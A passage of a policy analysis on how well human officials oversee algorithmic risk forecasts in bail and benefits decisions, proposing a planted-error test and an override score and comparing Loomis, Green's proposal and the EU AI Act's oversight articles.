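Monitoring also has limits. If the outcome is a new offence within two years, the agency learns about a fault two years late. It can't check forecasts for detained people, because it can't see what they would have done if released. The tool can also change the outcomes it predicts. For example, if courts send extra reminders to high-risk defendants, more of them will turn up, and the forecasts will look too high. Averages will hide a mistake about one person. The managers who bought the tool may not want to find that it has stopped working, which is a good reason to have an outsider compare the forecasts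 with the outcomes.

### A test on 1,000 cases

An agency can test which of these problems it has before it adopts a tool. The test needs to use closed cases so that mistakes harm nobody.

1. Take 1,000 cases with known outcomes that the developers did not use to fit the algorithm. Keep the unusual ones.
2. Plant errors in the data behind 20 of the algorithm's forecasts, copying faults that the agency has seen before. Leave the correct facts in the file, where an official could find them.
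3. Ask 20 officials to forecast 50 cases each without the algorithm, and then 50 different cases each with it. Every case then has forecasts from the algorithm, an unaided official and an assisted official. The unaided forecasts come first because people seem to learn from the algorithm's numbers, although this order gives the assisted forecasts the benefit of practice.
4. Let assisted officials change the forecast, and separately tick a box if they think it rests on wrong facts.
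5. Before anyone starts, fix the measures and the pass mark. The measures should include Brier loss, calibration, AUC, a cost-weighted loss with the agency's own ratio of costs, and results by race.

The detection rate is the share of planted errors that officials flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound forecasts that they flag. Suppose the assisted officials flag 14 of the 20 planted errors (70%) and 49 of the 980 sound forecasts (5%). Then only 14 of their 63 flags (22%) are correct. With so few planted errors, the true detection rate could be from about 46% to 88%.

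Suppose each planted error lowers a correct forecast of 0.6 to 0.2, and officials restore it to 0.6 whenever they catch the error. Assume also that they move a sound forecast by 0.2 when they raise a false alarm, and make uninformed changes, typically of 0.1, to the other 937 forecasts. The table shows the expected change in total Brier loss compared with the algorithm, under three rules about what officials may change.

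| Officials may change | Unflagged forecasts | False alarms | Planted errors caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any forecast | +9.37 | +1.96 | −2.24 | +9.09 |
| Only forecasts they flag | 0 | +1.96 | −2.24 | −0.28 |
| Only flagged forecasts that a colleague also finds wrong | 0 | +0.20 | −2.24 | −2.04 |

(The last row assumes that the colleague confirms all 14 real errors and throws out 44 of the 49 false alarms.)

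Under the first rule, the officials trail the algorithm by 0.009 per case, although they catch most of its errors. They would look useless if a report gave only the gap, and excellent if it gave only the detection rate. In this example, the remedy is to keep the officials as reviewers but stop the small adjustments.

Outcomes from 1,000 cases are enough to show that free adjustment does harm but not that the stricter rules help, because chance would typically shift the first total by about 3.4 and the others by 1.5 to 2. The planted errors are more informative because the agency can grade each correction against what the algorithm would have forecast from the correct record, without relying on the outcome.

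An assessment of human overseers should grade how well they correct an algorithm's bad advice, as well as whether they spot it. In *Human Oversight Done Right*, a policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) describes an experiment he ran with Biermann and Horton. A simple explanation helped more participants recognise that an algorithm was biased, but their average decisions did not improve. Feedback on past decisions improved both recognition and decisions. Walter concludes that spotting bad advice and correcting it are separate skills.

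Planted errors are also probably more common than real ones. If real faults affect one case in 1,000, and officials perform as they did in the test, the strictest rule saves about 0.11 cases per 1,000 and loses about 0.20 to the remaining false alarms. Flagging would then be worthwhile only if missing a real fault did much more harm than raising a false alarm. Officials may also be less alert when they expect errors to be rare.

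Comparing officials' forecasts with and without the tool shows whether it helps at all. If assisted officials do no better than unaided ones, the agency has little reason to buy it, however accurate the tool is on its own.

### A running score of overrides

After adoption, the agency can keep scoring officials' overrides. For each one, it records the algorithm's forecast r, the official's adjustment d, the stated reason and, later, the outcome y. It then adds up d² − 2d(y − r), the change in Brier loss, across all overrides. A negative total means the overrides have made the forecasts more accurate overall.

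Suppose an official raised 50 forecasts from 0.3 to 0.4, and 22 of the 50 defendants then missed court. The algorithm's forecasts implied 15. The change in total squared error is 50 × 0.01 − 2 × 0.1 × 7 = −0.9, so the official's changes helped. If each defendant's true risk had been 0.3, a result at least this good would have had about a 2.5% chance. But if 20 officials all made such changes with no information beyond the algorithm's forecasts, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would do this well. The agency should wait for a second batch of cases before giving any official more or less freedom to change forecasts.

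In bail cases, the score leaves out every override that ended in detention. To evaluate those overrides, the agency would need a method like Angelova and colleagues' comparison of judges who release different shares of defendants.

### Evidence before adoption

Green would require evidence of this kind before an agency uses a tool. Under his proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, the agency must first write a report justifying the algorithm. He would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the tool is. For other uses, whether the algorithm is justified depends on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how far the algorithm deserves trust. A tool deserves trust only if it is transparent and has passed tests on the task in question, with stricter tests where mistakes do more harm.

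| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People only |
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly the algorithm, perhaps under light supervision | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green suggests laboratory tests with laypeople to find the main problems, then tests with the officials who will use the tool, and monitoring after adoption. In the second stage of his proposal, the public or an elected body reviews the agency's report and can refuse permission. His model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. None of the policies he surveyed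 required testing people and the algorithm together before use.

This puts the burden on the managers and vendors who can change the system, and it would make it harder for them to blame a caseworker for missing an error that nobody had shown caseworkers could catch. But it is unequal, because the agency must prove that the algorithm improves decisions while unaided officials can carry on without proving anything. In most of the experiments, assisted people forecast better than unaided people. Green answers that agencies have other ways to constrain officials and other reforms to try. A fairer rule would still require measuring how well officials do now, as the 1,000-case test does with its unaided forecasts.

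Tests with laypeople can also mislead, because laypeople might fail at a kind of review that experienced call workers can do. Green treats these tests only as a first step, and an agency should not reject a form of oversight based on their results alone.

Walter also wants compulsory tests, which in their simplest form would compare outcomes with and without human oversight. He cites Green as a researcher who would abandon human oversight altogether, but Green explicitly rejects that. They differ more over what should happen when oversight fails its test. Walter would limit or forbid the human intervention, while Green would generally not let the agency use the algorithm in that decision unless the agency could justify letting the algorithm work largely alone.

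### Frameworks for effective oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three ways of doing this, from easiest to hardest. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person finds inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. Synergy requires error detection and also relying on the system when it works.

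The officials in the worked example detect errors but do not achieve synergy. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm they do when they change sound forecasts, so an agency that promises only error detection still has to report its false alarms.

Gaube and colleagues also spread oversight over several layers. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects individual reports, a system designer watches for declining performance over many reports, and a compliance officer can require retraining. Like Green, they look beyond the person who handles the case, but their framework is mainly for assigning the work of oversight, while his proposal is for deciding whether an agency may start using the tool.

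Reviewers also need the right working conditions. Faas and colleagues cite a framework by Sterz and colleagues, in which overseers are effective only if they have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own actions and the right intentions. A benefits caseworker who has formal authority but no time to read the file lacks the necessary knowledge, and training would not supply it. The workshop participants asked for a clear role, insight into how the system reached its marks, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with other reviewers. These requests are plausible, but the workshops produced only paper designs. An agency could test a finished screen by planting errors and comparing how often reviewers catch them on the new screen and the old one.

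### The warnings in *Loomis*

Courts and legislatures have mostly regulated the information and powers that reviewers receive. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin reviewed the case of a man who had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. When the trial judge ruled out probation, he mentioned the score, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision.

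The court held that a risk score may not determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. Nor may it be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Any presentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment must warn the judge that:

- the company treats the tool as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the facts or calculates the score;
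- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin;
- some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
- such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

In the second warning, the court told judges that COMPAS had not been tested locally. The court could have required such a test before the tool was used, but chose not to. It also cautioned judges that COMPAS identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals. The same limit applies to any forecast based on past cases, including a judge's own.

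The court expected judges to use discretion as corrections staff do. It quoted the state's Department of Corrections, which predicts that staff will disagree with a tool such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool does not capture. A 10% override rate would not show whether staff had overridden the tool in the right cases.

Abrahamson concluded in a concurring opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* that a court using a risk assessment tool must set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. That would help a defendant who wants to appeal. But even if a judge read every warning and explained every sentence, others might still not know whether the judge had used the scores well.

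### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates oversight in more detail. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

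- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, meaning the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 14's warning about automation bias covers only one of the two reviewer mistakes that Walter distinguishes, which is failing to correct wrong advice. The article doesn't mention the other, wrongly correcting sound advice, which most plausibly explains the gap in the pretrial experiments. An official who took the warning seriously might make more uninformed changes.

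Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person wrongly accepts 20% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 4%. The figure could stay close to 20% if the same blurred images mislead them both.

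The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, has duties of its own. The European Commission's *Article 26*, in its original wording, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it, and keep its logs for at least six months. If a tool predicts offences over two years, six months of logs would be too short to keep a running score of how overrides turned out.

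None of these duties applies yet. The Act's original schedule would have brought all its rules into application by 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the dates for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates:

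| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by product-safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Most systems already in use by then are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, so a welfare agency could keep using an existing tool for almost four more years before Article 14 applies.

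### Whether either rule requires proof

*Loomis* requires no evidence that judges who see COMPAS scores sentence better than judges who do not, or that the warnings affect how judges use the scores. Article 14 comes closer to requiring such evidence, because it refers to people overseeing a system "effectively", but its detailed list covers what the reviewer must be able to understand and do. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires a comparison between the assisted person and the algorithm alone, or sets a rate at which reviewers must detect errors.

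*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that other articles of the Act cover risk management, data governance and accuracy. A provider may therefore have to show that the algorithm is accurate and, separately, that someone can override it, without any explicit duty to measure the effect of overrides. A deployer could appoint a trained official who has full authority and a stop button but misses every planted error and makes 50 sound forecasts worse.

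Regulators could still ask for better evidence under the existing wording. Under Article 14, overseers should be able to detect anomalies, and a test with planted errors measures that directly. The technical standards still in preparation could specify such a test and a limit on false alarms. Without such a test, a provider can meet the listed requirements with a manual, a training course and an override button.
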